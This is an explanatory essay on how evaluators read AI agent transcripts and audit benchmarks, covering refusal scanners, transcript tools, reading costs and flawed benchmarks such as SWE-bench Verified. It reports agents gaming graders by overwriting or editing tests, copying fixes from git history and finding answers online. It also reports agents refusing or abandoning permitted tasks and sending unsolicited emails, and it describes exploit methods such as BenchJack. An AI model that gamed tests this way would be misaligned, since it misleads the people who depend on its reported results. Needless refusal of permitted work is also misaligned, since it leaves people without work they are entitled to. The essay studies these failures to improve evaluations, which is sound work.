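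Dubois and colleagues describe a model that scored unexpectedly low on hacking puzzles. They read a selection of transcripts and saw that the agent sometimes declined to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. They then wrote a simple search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed others because models refuse in many different ways. They might not have thought to count refusals without first reading some transcripts, and they could discover that the search was missing some only by reading more.

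The shadow evaluations partly test how much experts can anticipate. Twelve of the collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, such as running experiments too small to settle the question. Nine expected the logs to show an agent stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but the agents got past every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw. Reviewers using a checklist based on these predictions would have caught one of the main problems but put a lot of effort into looking for one that hardly arose.

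None of this shows that people notice more than models do. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used language models to help inspect the logs and found behaviours nobody had reported before, such as agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. The CRUX teams also used automated tools, so it is hard to tell how much they found through unaided reading. A fair comparison would give people and models the same transcripts and equally open instructions, then count the real problems each group found.

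### What a handful of runs can support

Close reading of a few runs cannot establish how common a problem is. Five runs chosen at random have about a 59% chance of containing no example of a problem that affects one run in ten. Selecting runs deliberately finds problems faster but makes the percentages harder to interpret. If a reviewer reads the 20 shortest successes out of 1,000 runs and finds shortcuts in 12 of them, that is 60% of the runs read, but it establishes only that at least 1.2% of the full set contain a shortcut. Dubois and colleagues warn that exploring transcripts is not rigorous evidence on its own and that a systematic analysis has to follow.

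Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't rank models, because two attempts by one agent may differ more than two agents do. They reply that the evaluations aren't meant to measure rates, since a single published app proves that an agent can publish an app. This is a good argument about successes, but it doesn't apply to failures. Two rejected papers do not prove that agents can't do open-ended research, because a third attempt or a better scaffold might have succeeded.

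Kirgis and colleagues' conclusion about research therefore needs more support than their conclusion about the app. The unspent budgets and the repeat with another model provide some, but there were only five runs, two of them pilots. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The result is best read as evidence about particular models in the summer of 2026.

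It is also easy to read too much into one run. After the pilots, the team gave Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems. A human reader who has spent a week on one transcript could make the same mistake.

### Whether readers see what they expect

A long transcript contains thousands of events, and the reader decides which ones go into the report. Pilditch and colleagues list "isolated qualitative anecdotes" among the risks when evaluators can afford only a few runs. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have noticed failures that fit their expectations more readily than others, since some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon. Their coauthors also disagreed about whether the failures showed a lack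 of creativity, faulty reasoning, or an agent fixed on its first idea.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question, both of which could have made them harsher. But some of their complaints do not depend on taste, such as the detector paper reviewer's objection that the agent had tested a few signals and then concluded that no signal could work.

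One safeguard is to decide in advance what help people may give the agent, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend in a longer essay version of their paper, also titled *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Otherwise, evaluators can call an intervention incidental after the fact and credit the agent with work that a person made possible. The app experiment largely followed this advice, but the team still had to make what they describe as a judgement call about whether the scaffold crash counted against the agent.

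The shadow evaluations relied more on recording interventions as they happened. The agents got the extra day after submitting drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", and the team later asked for a more readable rewrite. Both interventions helped the agents, which makes the rejections more convincing. If the papers had been accepted, a critic could reasonably have asked how much the extra help contributed.

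Publishing the logs is another safeguard, because outsiders can check claims against the transcript or look for things the first readers ignored. The CRUX team released the full logs of the app run. For the shadow evaluations, they held back the detailed logs of the detector project because the human paper on that question was not yet public. Publishing logs also helps only if outsiders read them. Pilditch and colleagues have analysed one CRUX run with their Transect software, but Pilditch also worked on the shadow evaluations, so the check was not fully independent.

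### When one run is too long

The 13-million-token run in the previous section was an attempt at the detector question, so the reading estimates there apply to this kind of evaluation. Doing fewer runs avoids having thousands of transcripts, but each remaining one may still take weeks to read. Kapoor and colleagues write in their essay that thorough human review of the longest transcripts is impractical and that no analysis of such logs is ever complete.

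Nine people are credited with leading or contributing to the log analysis for CRUX's shadow evaluations, which covered five runs, and AI tools assisted them. Grading the papers took further expert time, which is one reason the study covered only two research questions. Kirgis and colleagues do not report the total hours, so it is unclear whether this took less time per run than the reviews described earlier.

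Reading a run after it ends is also too late to prevent harm. The team checked on the app experiment every day, but nobody noticed the phone number until a later review, after the agent had sent it to Apple. In AI Village, a separate project in which agents pursue open-ended goals online, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend using a second agent to monitor the first as it acts and flag anything unusual. This would mean having a model read the whole run.

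## The case for having models read every run

Many evaluators already have language models read agents' transcripts, usually after the runs have finished. Some want models to read every transcript, while people write the rubric (the rules for labelling a transcript) and check a sample of the labels. The main supporters of this approach are AISI, CAISI, the Princeton researchers behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and CRUX, and two organisations that build transcript software, Meridian Labs and Transluce. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes such tools as a way for evaluators to catch more measurement problems as agents work longer.

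These groups work closely together. Staff from AISI, CAISI, Princeton and Meridian Labs helped write the guide by Dubois and colleagues, and staff from Princeton, AISI, Meridian Labs and Transluce helped write the log-analysis paper by Kirgis and colleagues. Three of the groups also make the best-known tools. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five unconnected groups would be, though few people have more practical experience of the work.

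The main reason to read every run is that small samples miss rare problems. If a problem affects one run in 500, a collection the size of AISI's 6,390 hacking transcripts would contain about 13 cases, but a person who reads 50 transcripts chosen at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them. Checking every run against the same rubric also makes agents easier to compare.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that models can check agents' runs even though the same models are unreliable as agents, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed piece of text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That seems right for checking whether an agent opened the git history. It is less convincing for deciding whether an agent gave up on a research idea too early, because the model reading the run then needs much the same judgement that the agent lacked.

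### Building a refusal scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide transcript analysis into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the transcripts in a database, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner automatically checks transcripts for one kind of event, using a text pattern or a language model. Their worked example is a scanner for refusals on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles.

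Dubois and colleagues wanted to find out whether anything had made the Cybench scores inaccurate. Agents attempted each puzzle ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and no limit on how many answers they could submit. The team then built a database of transcripts from several models and removed empty and incomplete runs. Removing them makes the data easier to analyse, but an evaluator looking for faults should first check why those runs were incomplete.

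The exploratory reading led to the keyword search described earlier, which missed many refusals. A longer keyword list might have helped, but the wording of refusals varied between model generations. A list that suited one model could still undercount another's refusals, so comparing their counts would partly measure differences in wording. A match also doesn't show what the agent did next. An agent that writes "sorry" about a typing error would match, as would one that hesitates and then solves the puzzle.

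They therefore narrowed the question from whether they could trust the evaluation to whether refusals were causing agents to fail. A refusal could be direct ("I'm not able to") or indirect, such as evading the topic or drifting into unrelated activity. They wrote a rubric with four categories for a language model to apply.

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Makes an honest attempt at the puzzle |
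| Partial refusal | Refuses at some point but still makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoids the puzzle without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | Keeps refusing and never attempts the puzzle |

A yes-or-no label would have grouped an agent that hesitated once with one that never started. To tell the categories apart, the scanner had to read whole transcripts instead of stopping at the first refusal, because a partial refusal looks like a critical one until the agent gets back to work.

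They tried the scanner on ten transcripts and then on ten more. Sometimes the model kept working on the hacking puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so they rewrote the prompt to make clear that its job was to grade.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled a set of transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scanner's. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, the scanner's F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision (P), the share of the scanner's flags that are real refusals, with sensitivity (S), the share of real refusals that it finds:

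F1 = 2PS ÷ (P + S)

The score is 1 only if the scanner makes no mistakes. With all four categories, the scanner agreed with the researcher on 99.0% of transcripts. Dubois and colleagues say the set has 400 transcripts, so the score corresponds to about one mistake and the 99.0% agreement to about four. But they also describe the set as a quarter of their data, which would be about 312 of the 1,247 transcripts in their database, and they name both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanning model. The result shows that a scanner can do this job very well, but the details are too unclear to reproduce it exactly.

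Refusals are also fairly easy for scanners to detect. Dubois and colleagues note that what counts as a refusal is relatively objective, so one researcher's labels were enough. They add that scanners do better with explicit signs of a shortcut than with subtle ones.

The validation also exposed a gap in the rubric. Some models abandoned a puzzle after declaring it unsolvable or blaming the software environment, so Dubois and colleagues added such cases to the definition of an indirect refusal. This is reasonable if the model's claim is false. But if the environment was broken, the run is a different kind of false fail, and the evaluator should repair the environment rather than try to persuade the model not to refuse.

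They then compared the revised scanner with the validation set again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using fresh transcripts for this where possible, because a rubric adjusted to fit particular cases tends to look better on those cases than on new ones.

The last step is to use the labels, either by rerunning the attempts that ended in refusal or by analysing how refusals relate to scores. Kirgis and colleagues advise starting by comparing how often the label occurs in passing and failing attempts.

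Kirgis and colleagues suggest calculating a risk ratio, which is the pass rate of runs with a given label divided by the pass rate of runs without it. If agents pass 10% of the runs in which they refuse and 40% of the others, the ratio is 0.25. This doesn't show that refusals caused the difference, because hard puzzles might also provoke more refusals. With enough data, researchers can adjust for the puzzle and the model, but Kirgis and colleagues still warn against causal claims without an experiment, such as rerunning the same puzzles with a prompt that reduces refusals.

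### What the scanner reads and reports

Reading the whole transcript was right for refusals, but models often overlook material in the middle of a long text. Splitting the transcript into pieces reduces this problem and shows where in the run an event happened, but it can also separate related events. In the website run described earlier, the command failed at step 2 and the first visible consequence came at step 23, so a scanner that read ten steps at a time would never see both together. Very long runs have to be split. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, so a run of 13 million tokens would need at least 15 pieces.

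Evaluators can also save money by having the scanner read only some types of message. To find missing software, for example, Dubois and colleagues search tool outputs for "command not found", which doesn't require a language model. But filtering can remove the evidence of a problem. The agent in the chiller example reported anomalies that its detection tool had not found, and a scanner that read only the agent's messages would have missed the discrepancy.

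Default settings can cause the same problem. Dubois and colleagues used Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. Its function for turning messages into text for the reader leaves out system messages unless the user changes the setting. If those messages contain the rules the agent had to follow, the scanner can't tell that the agent broke them.

To detect shortcuts, a model reader also needs to be told what the agent was supposed to do. If a model saw only the actions of the CORE-Bench agent that read the labels from the plotting code, it might well conclude that the agent had found them efficiently. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest adding the intended solution to the scanner's prompt. For τ-Bench, Kirgis and colleagues similarly gave model readers the full instructions, the transcript, the agent's submission and the expected answer, but not the grader's decision, and asked whether the run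 should have counted as correct. Withholding the decision kept the readers from simply repeating it. People then checked each item by hand, which matters because the expected answer can be wrong.

Scanners sometimes report events that are not in the transcript. A good defence is to number the messages and require the scanner to cite the relevant ones, so that a person can check a flag by opening the cited messages instead of rereading the run. Dubois and colleagues also recommend asking for the explanation before the label, which makes the label easier to check and can reveal a confusing rubric. Citations help much less with missed problems, since a reviewer who sees "no refusal" usually has no particular message to open. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to review some unflagged transcripts too.

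Having several models read each run, or one model read it several times, helps identify unclear cases. If three models label a run as a refusal and two do not, a person should probably read it. Agreement is less informative, because models can share blind spots, and some favour their own output or that of similar models. Including a reader model from a different company than the agent's model reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

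### Scout for defined checks, Docent for open questions

Inspect Scout, designed by Meridian Labs, suits evaluators who already know what to look for. They write a scanner or pick a ready-made one and point it at a folder of transcripts. Scout processes 25 transcripts at a time by default and returns a table with an answer, an explanation and cited messages for each. Evaluators can then open any transcript in a viewer or compare the answers with human labels. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, attempts to use unavailable tools, and signs that a model has identified the run as a test.

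Transluce's Docent is better suited to questions about a whole collection, such as why one model does worse than another. The reviewer puts the question to a coding agent, which writes and runs the analysis. In an example from Transluce's entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench with the same scaffold. Docent traced the difference to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. The lower score understates what the newer model can do with more time, but it is a fair measure for a customer who needs the work done within the limit.

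An analysis by a coding agent is also an agent run that somebody may need to audit. The agent might misread the data or pick examples that support a neat story, and neither mistake would be visible in the finished report. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a feature meant to address this. The coding agent writes a plan of query steps, which select or count database records, and reading steps, in which a language model reads what a query returned. The reviewer can inspect each query, prompt and result, and can require approval before any reading step runs.

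In one example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a query selects 100 transcripts and a small model writes a one- or two-sentence summary of the mistakes in each. Another query collects the summaries, and a stronger model sorts them into 5 to 10 categories. The whole analysis takes 101 model calls. In a demonstration on the coding benchmark SWE-rebench, a model checked 200 successful runs for cheating, and Transluce reports finding cases within about 15 minutes.

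The plan makes mistakes easier to find, but someone still has to look for them. Users can turn off manual approval, and some of Transluce's own sample requests tell the coding agent to accept the plan automatically. Citations also go back only one step. In the example with 100 transcripts, the model that sorts the mistakes can cite the summaries but not the transcripts, so anyone checking a category has to go through the summaries to reach the transcripts. If the small model missed a mistake, the stronger one can't find it.

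Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably describe a difference even if there isn't a real one. It recommends having the model measure something in each transcript separately, such as how long the agent explored files before making changes, and then comparing the results.

### Transect for one long run

Scout and Docent work best with many runs. AISI and Meridian Labs built Transect for single runs that are too long for anyone to follow. It places the main events on a timeline measured in the main agent's outputs, and each label links to the part of the transcript it describes. Some of the timeline comes directly from the log, such as when the agent launched a sub-agent or a person sent a message. Language models add labels for what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluator defines in advance.

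Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on the 13-million-token research run discussed earlier. The timeline shows that the agent spent a long opening stretch mostly dealing with permissions and tools, often with help from the human operator. In the middle, it alternated between building tests, running models and trying to disprove its own claims. Towards the end, it alternated between writing and reviewing the paper.

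The timeline also showed how little work went into new ideas. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as proposing a hypothesis, compared with 56 labeled as reflecting on progress. Reviewing and writing the paper used about 10.7 million tokens, including the sub-agents' work, while developing a solution used about 22,000. A person who read the whole transcript might have formed the same impression but would have struggled to quantify it.

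These numbers depend on the labels. Each output could have only one, so an output that mentioned a new idea while fixing a bug might count only as debugging. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times and gave about 82% of them the same label each time. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels to test whether they are right. The agent also ran on Opus 4.7, so the model was labelling its own work. That matters less for sorting outputs by activity than it would for judging their quality, but labels from another model would have been a useful check.

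A model may also label a run without reading all of it. In this demonstration, the sub-agents generated most of the tokens, but their labels were based on the main agent's instructions, not on what they did. If a sub-agent was told to search the literature and invented references instead, its work would still be labelled a literature search. Transect has an experimental option that adds a short digest of each sub-agent's activity. Its standard labelling of the main agent also relies on excerpts of up to 300 characters from each message, although this demonstration used a custom scanner that read each output in full.

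Other checks, including a search of three publication databases, covered some of what the labels left out. The search confirmed 20 of the 46 references in the agent's paper and found matching titles for another eight, leaving 18 unconfirmed, compared with four of 69 in the human researchers' paper on the same question. The agent didn't necessarily invent the unconfirmed references, but 18 are few enough for a person to check. Pilditch and colleagues did not measure how much time the software saves or whether reviewers reach better conclusions with it.

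*From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, puts more emphasis on the human reviewer. It describes Automated Information Triage, in which experts first decide what the evaluation is supposed to show and what would count as progress. Scanners and model readers then pick out the key decisions in a run and link them to the transcript for the experts to review.

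*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents software for labelling individual steps. A model reads ten runs and suggests up to three questions to ask about each step, and the user can edit these questions. The model and the user then answer the same questions, and the software measures how often they agree. In a small test, two models gave the same answer to 20 of 22 questions. The model can answer first, which saves time but makes it easy for the user to go along with its answers. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the scanner's answers from people who label a validation set.

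### What one reading costs

The price of having a model read a transcript once is a simple sum:

cost = transcript tokens × input price + answer tokens × output price

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading 13 million tokens costs $104. If the model writes one token of labels and explanations for every 100 it reads, that adds $5.20, for a total of about $109. The table applies the same assumption to other models.

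| Reader | Input and output price per million tokens | One reading of 13 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $109 |
| GPT-6 Astra, pieces of up to 272,000 tokens | $10 and $50 | $137 |
| GPT-6 Astra, longer pieces | $20 and $75 | $270 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $27 |

GPT-6 Astra appears twice because OpenAI charges more for the whole request when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. Smaller pieces are therefore cheaper, and they are also easier for the model to read. OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-6 Sol are much lower. Submitting requests in batches often halves the price for evaluators who can wait for the results, and would bring the Fable 5.2 reading down to about $55.

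A person would need at least 65 hours to review the same run, by the lower of the earlier estimates, and paying a machine-learning researcher for that time would cost far more than $109. The difference is also large for ordinary benchmarks. If AISI's 6,390 hacking transcripts averaged 150,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a novel, reading them all once would cost about $7,700 in input tokens with Fable 5.2 or $1,900 with GPT-6 Sol. One person would need 4,260 hours, by the earlier estimate.

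Repeated context can inflate estimates of both cost and reading time. At $8 per million tokens, a run of 1 billion tokens would cost $8,000 to read if repeated context were counted every time. If the agent wrote 0.5% of those tokens, reading the run without the repeats would cost only $40 plus the cost of the tool outputs.

Labelling a run can also cost much more than reading it once. In the Transect demonstration, the model labelled each output five times, each time seeing up to three outputs before and after it. The same text could therefore go through the model up to 35 times for each set of labels. If the main agent's outputs came to about 1.4 million tokens, 11% of the total, the model would read up to 50 million input tokens, which would cost up to $400 at Fable 5.2's price. This is nearly four times the cost of reading the entire run once, and the labels would cover only the main agent.

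Evaluators also have to pay for test runs of the scanner and for people to write the rubric and label the validation set. If the model that reads the runs is cheap, those people may well cost more than the model.

### Whether more runs would be a better use of the money

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that an evaluator with a fixed budget may learn more from extra runs or items than from having expensive models read long transcripts several times. They reply that reading a transcript costs less than running the agent, because a reader goes through the transcript only a few times, while an agent processes its growing history at every step.

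This difference has shrunk because model providers now give large discounts on text that a model has recently processed. In the earlier example of a run with 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the agent processes 20.1 million tokens. At $8 per million, this input would cost about $161, or 100 times as much as reading the 200,000-token transcript once. But Anthropic charges $0.20 per million for repeated text that it has stored, which reduces the agent's input cost to about $5.60, while one reading costs $1.60. The agent also writes far more than the reader, which makes the run somewhat more expensive, but the cost of reading is no longer trivial by comparison.

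Even so, reading every run once is usually the better use of the money. Suppose an agent passes half of 1,000 such runs. Reading them all would cost $1,600, which would pay for about 290 more runs. If the runs are independent, the extra ones would reduce the margin of error (at 95% confidence) from about 3.1 percentage points to 2.7. But if the grader wrongly passes 5% of all the runs, the score would be about 5 points too high with either 1,000 or 1,290 runs, because adding runs doesn't correct a mistake the grader keeps making.

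The case for reading is even stronger when each run is expensive. Each agent in CRUX's shadow evaluations had $3,000 for model use, so skipping a $109 reading would cover less than 4% of another agent's budget. The reading could show why an agent failed, but not how often other attempts would fail in the same way. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that better analysis does not make up for having too few runs.

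The objection is much stronger against repeated readings. Five readings of the 200-step run would cost $8, more than the agent's own input cost, and the fifth would probably reveal much less than the first. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that reading a small set of logs closely is worth more than additional runs. They don't quantify this, and their argument supports reading some transcripts closely, not having the best available model read all of them.

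It is cheaper to have a low-cost model read every run and a stronger one read only the runs that the first model flags. For the 1,000 runs in the example, GPT-6 Sol could read every transcript for $400. If it flagged a tenth of them, Fable 5.2 could read those for another $160. The total of $560 is about a third of the cost of having Fable 5.2 read them all. The stronger model would catch many of the false alarms, but it would miss any problem in a run that the cheaper model hadn't flagged.

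## The case for checking tasks and graders instead of runs

Evaluators should repair faulty tasks and graders because flagging a bad run leaves the fault for the next agent to exploit, while a repair protects every later result from it. Taken to its conclusion, this argument means evaluators should spend their time on tasks and graders and leave most transcripts unread. Few researchers go that far, but Kirgis and colleagues raise the objection to their own position that nobody should need to analyse a benchmark's logs if its designers implement it properly.

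### One check for every later run

Checking items takes less time than reading runs when a benchmark is used on many agents. The time needed to check items is the number of items times the reviewers per item times the hours each reviewer spends on an item, so it doesn't grow with the number of agents or attempts. If two people each spend two and a half hours on each of 500 items, the check takes 2,500 hours. By the earlier estimate, reading one attempt at each item takes 333 hours per agent, so the item check takes as long as reading the runs of seven or eight agents. Evaluators use a popular benchmark on far more agents than that. If runs become ten times as long, the item check takes about the same time, although longer tasks tend to have larger environments to inspect.

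Supporters of this view can also defend some shortcuts. They can use an argument that Kirgis and colleagues call "a win is a win": an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen route has still shown that it can succeed, and evaluators should not dictate the route. Separate tests can check for costly actions or recurring failures. The argument is somewhat persuasive in cases like the CORE-Bench agent that read the line labels from the plotting code.

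Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is useful because it predicts how an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the environment changed slightly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied a bug fix from a project's git history, which contained the fix only because the item was based on an old bug. It couldn't do the same for a customer's new bug, because the fix wouldn't be in the history yet.

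The principle therefore works for shortcuts that would also exist in real use. To apply it to a particular pass, an auditor has to find out how the agent passed, which usually requires reading the run. The alternative is to remove the unrealistic shortcuts beforehand.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew on 17 widely used benchmarks to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, so a leaked answer violates it. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent completed the task, so a test that accepts wrong code violates it.

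Under the checklist, developers should clear out leftover data before each task, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, avoid websites that may change, and write a solver that proves the task is possible. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software work, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password, so it could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100%. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, 13 of the 46 browser problems no longer worked because the websites had changed.

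Developers can find faults like these without reading transcripts, but the checklist still requires some runs because it includes looking for odd results in pilot tests. In CVE-Bench, agents attack web applications, and one goal is to make the application contact a forbidden server. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents passed this test with suspicious consistency in trial runs. The agents could contact the server themselves, without attacking the application.

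### Final states and hidden tests

Many graders check the final state of the environment, such as an airline's database. Zhu and colleagues recommend that these graders accept every final state a successful agent could produce, check the parts of the environment that should not have changed, and require a result too complex to reach by accident.

τ-Bench failed the last of these. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes all of them, and this was enough to beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent is a very cheap test that any benchmark developer could use. Even a well-designed final-state check would miss the "corrupt successes" described earlier, though, because it ignores the steps that led to the result.

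A hidden second set of tests can help detect code that handles only the visible tests. An agent that can see the tests may write such code, which will probably fail tests it wasn't written for. SpecBench, reviewed by Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, measures the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) applies the idea to data analysis. It plants a shortcut in the public data but not in the held-out data, so an agent that relies on the shortcut does worse on the held-out data.

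Hidden tests would not catch the agent that copied the developers' fix from the git history, because that fix is correct and should pass both sets of tests.

### Language models as item auditors

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work with BenchGuard, which gives a language model an item's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment settings in a single prompt and asks it to find contradictions between them. In one item from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In another, the instructions required chemical formulas in a notation called SMILES, but the grading script checked for drug names. Both items had passed several rounds of human review. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects that Tu and colleagues reported.

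BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a more independent test, because experts had already revised 17 of the 50 items that Tu and colleagues audited. These revisions addressed 24 separate issues. The best model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20. The five audits cost less than $15 in total, far less than one reading of the 13-million-token research run. They produced 383 findings, but Tu and colleagues needed less than an hour to check all the ones that didn't match an expert revision. Some of these unmatched findings were probably real faults that the experts had missed. In one item, for example, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned, and all five models flagged it.

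Auto Benchmark Audit is much broader. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. People reviewed 56 of the major findings and fully agreed with 73% of them, and at least partly agreed with 91%. The true share of broken tasks could be lower than 25.7% because of false alarms, or higher because of faults the agent missed.

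Both tools are better suited to finding false fails than false passes. Wang and colleagues define a major issue as one that makes a task unsolvable, although they also look for graders that accept wrong answers. BenchGuard sorts defects into 14 types, none of which covers answers left where the agent can find them.

### Agents told to look for shortcuts

An auditor finds loopholes more easily when it is trying to exploit them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, an agent that sets up a benchmark, figures out how scoring works, lists possible flaws and produces working exploits. According to Luo and colleagues, it scored nearly 100% on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks.

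Luo and colleagues describe a "hacker-fixer loop", in which one agent attacks the grader, another repairs it and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. An attacker could exploit 16% of 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks using the task description alone. On KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics processors, the repairs cut the attacker's success rate from 62% to zero. A more capable attacker might still exploit the repaired graders.

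Checking tasks and graders lets evaluators close a loophole before any agent under test has used it, whereas reading transcripts reveals a loophole only after an agent has tried it. But other agents may not use the exploits that BenchJack builds, so an evaluator who wants to know whether last year's scores were inflated still has to look at last year's runs.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

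Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found a way to count false passes without reading any transcripts. They altered the tests in some coding tasks to contradict the task description, and gave other tasks a second test that contradicted the first. If the description says a function should return 4 for a certain input, the altered test might require 5. They told the agent to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass is a false pass.

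Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench version, Zhong and colleagues kept only tests that failed both with the developers' real fix and with no fix. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the altered-value tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter programming problems.

These rates depend heavily on the setup. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting the model stop and flag a problem for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought false passes close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues still needed the transcripts to find out how the models had passed. Some edited the tests, and others wrote functions that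 counted their own calls and gave different answers to the same input.

Impossible tasks need checking too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports excluding 54 of the 348 altered-value SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 contradictory ones because the altered test files were broken, some so badly that they would not compile. The original quality check could easily miss this, because a broken test file, like a properly altered one, fails with or without the real fix.

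A more basic limitation is that an agent may cheat only when a task is impossible. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) therefore offers shortcuts in tasks that also have honest solutions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts the solution and tests for each of 89 tasks in a special folder and records whether the agent uses them. If the agent finds a different shortcut, the benchmark counts the run as honest. An evaluator can use tests like these to identify which models to suspect, but not which passes on an ordinary benchmark are false.

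### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a good test of the case for checking items because people checked its items unusually carefully. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, used bugs that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix. To pass, its repair must satisfy the hidden tests that came with the developers' fix and must not break anything else.

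According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three developers reviewed each item, and a serious objection from any of them excluded it. They flagged 61.1% of the items for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The screening excluded 68.3% of the items in all, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on those 500, compared with 16% on the original set.

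Both main screening questions were about false fails. Reviewers could use a free-text field to mention other problems, such as tests that were easy to game, but OpenAI does not describe systematically searching the agent's environment for answers.

In 2025, Kahn, Kreuk and others reported on the project's GitHub page that agents could see the future state of the code. The agents' copies of the code still contained commits made after the bug report, including the fix, and an agent could find them with ordinary git commands. Kirgis and colleagues cite this report as an example of a shortcut. A reviewer comparing a description with a set of tests would have had little reason to look for later commits.

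Some tests were also too lax. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents could pass 5.2% of the items without a correct repair, and report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 items, which is 16% of the full benchmark. For example, one item's tests required a specific function name that was not in the description. All of the faulty items had passed the 2024 screening.

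OpenAI's second reason was contamination. The bugs and fixes are public, and every frontier model it tested could reproduce some fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory. No check at release could have prevented this, because a sound item stops being sound for any model that later trains on its answer. One clue came from a transcript in which GPT-5.2 passed an item whose tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify. Its reasoning mentioned that the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

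OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. But OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The automated part of the audit identified 200 broken tasks, and the human reviewers identified 249.

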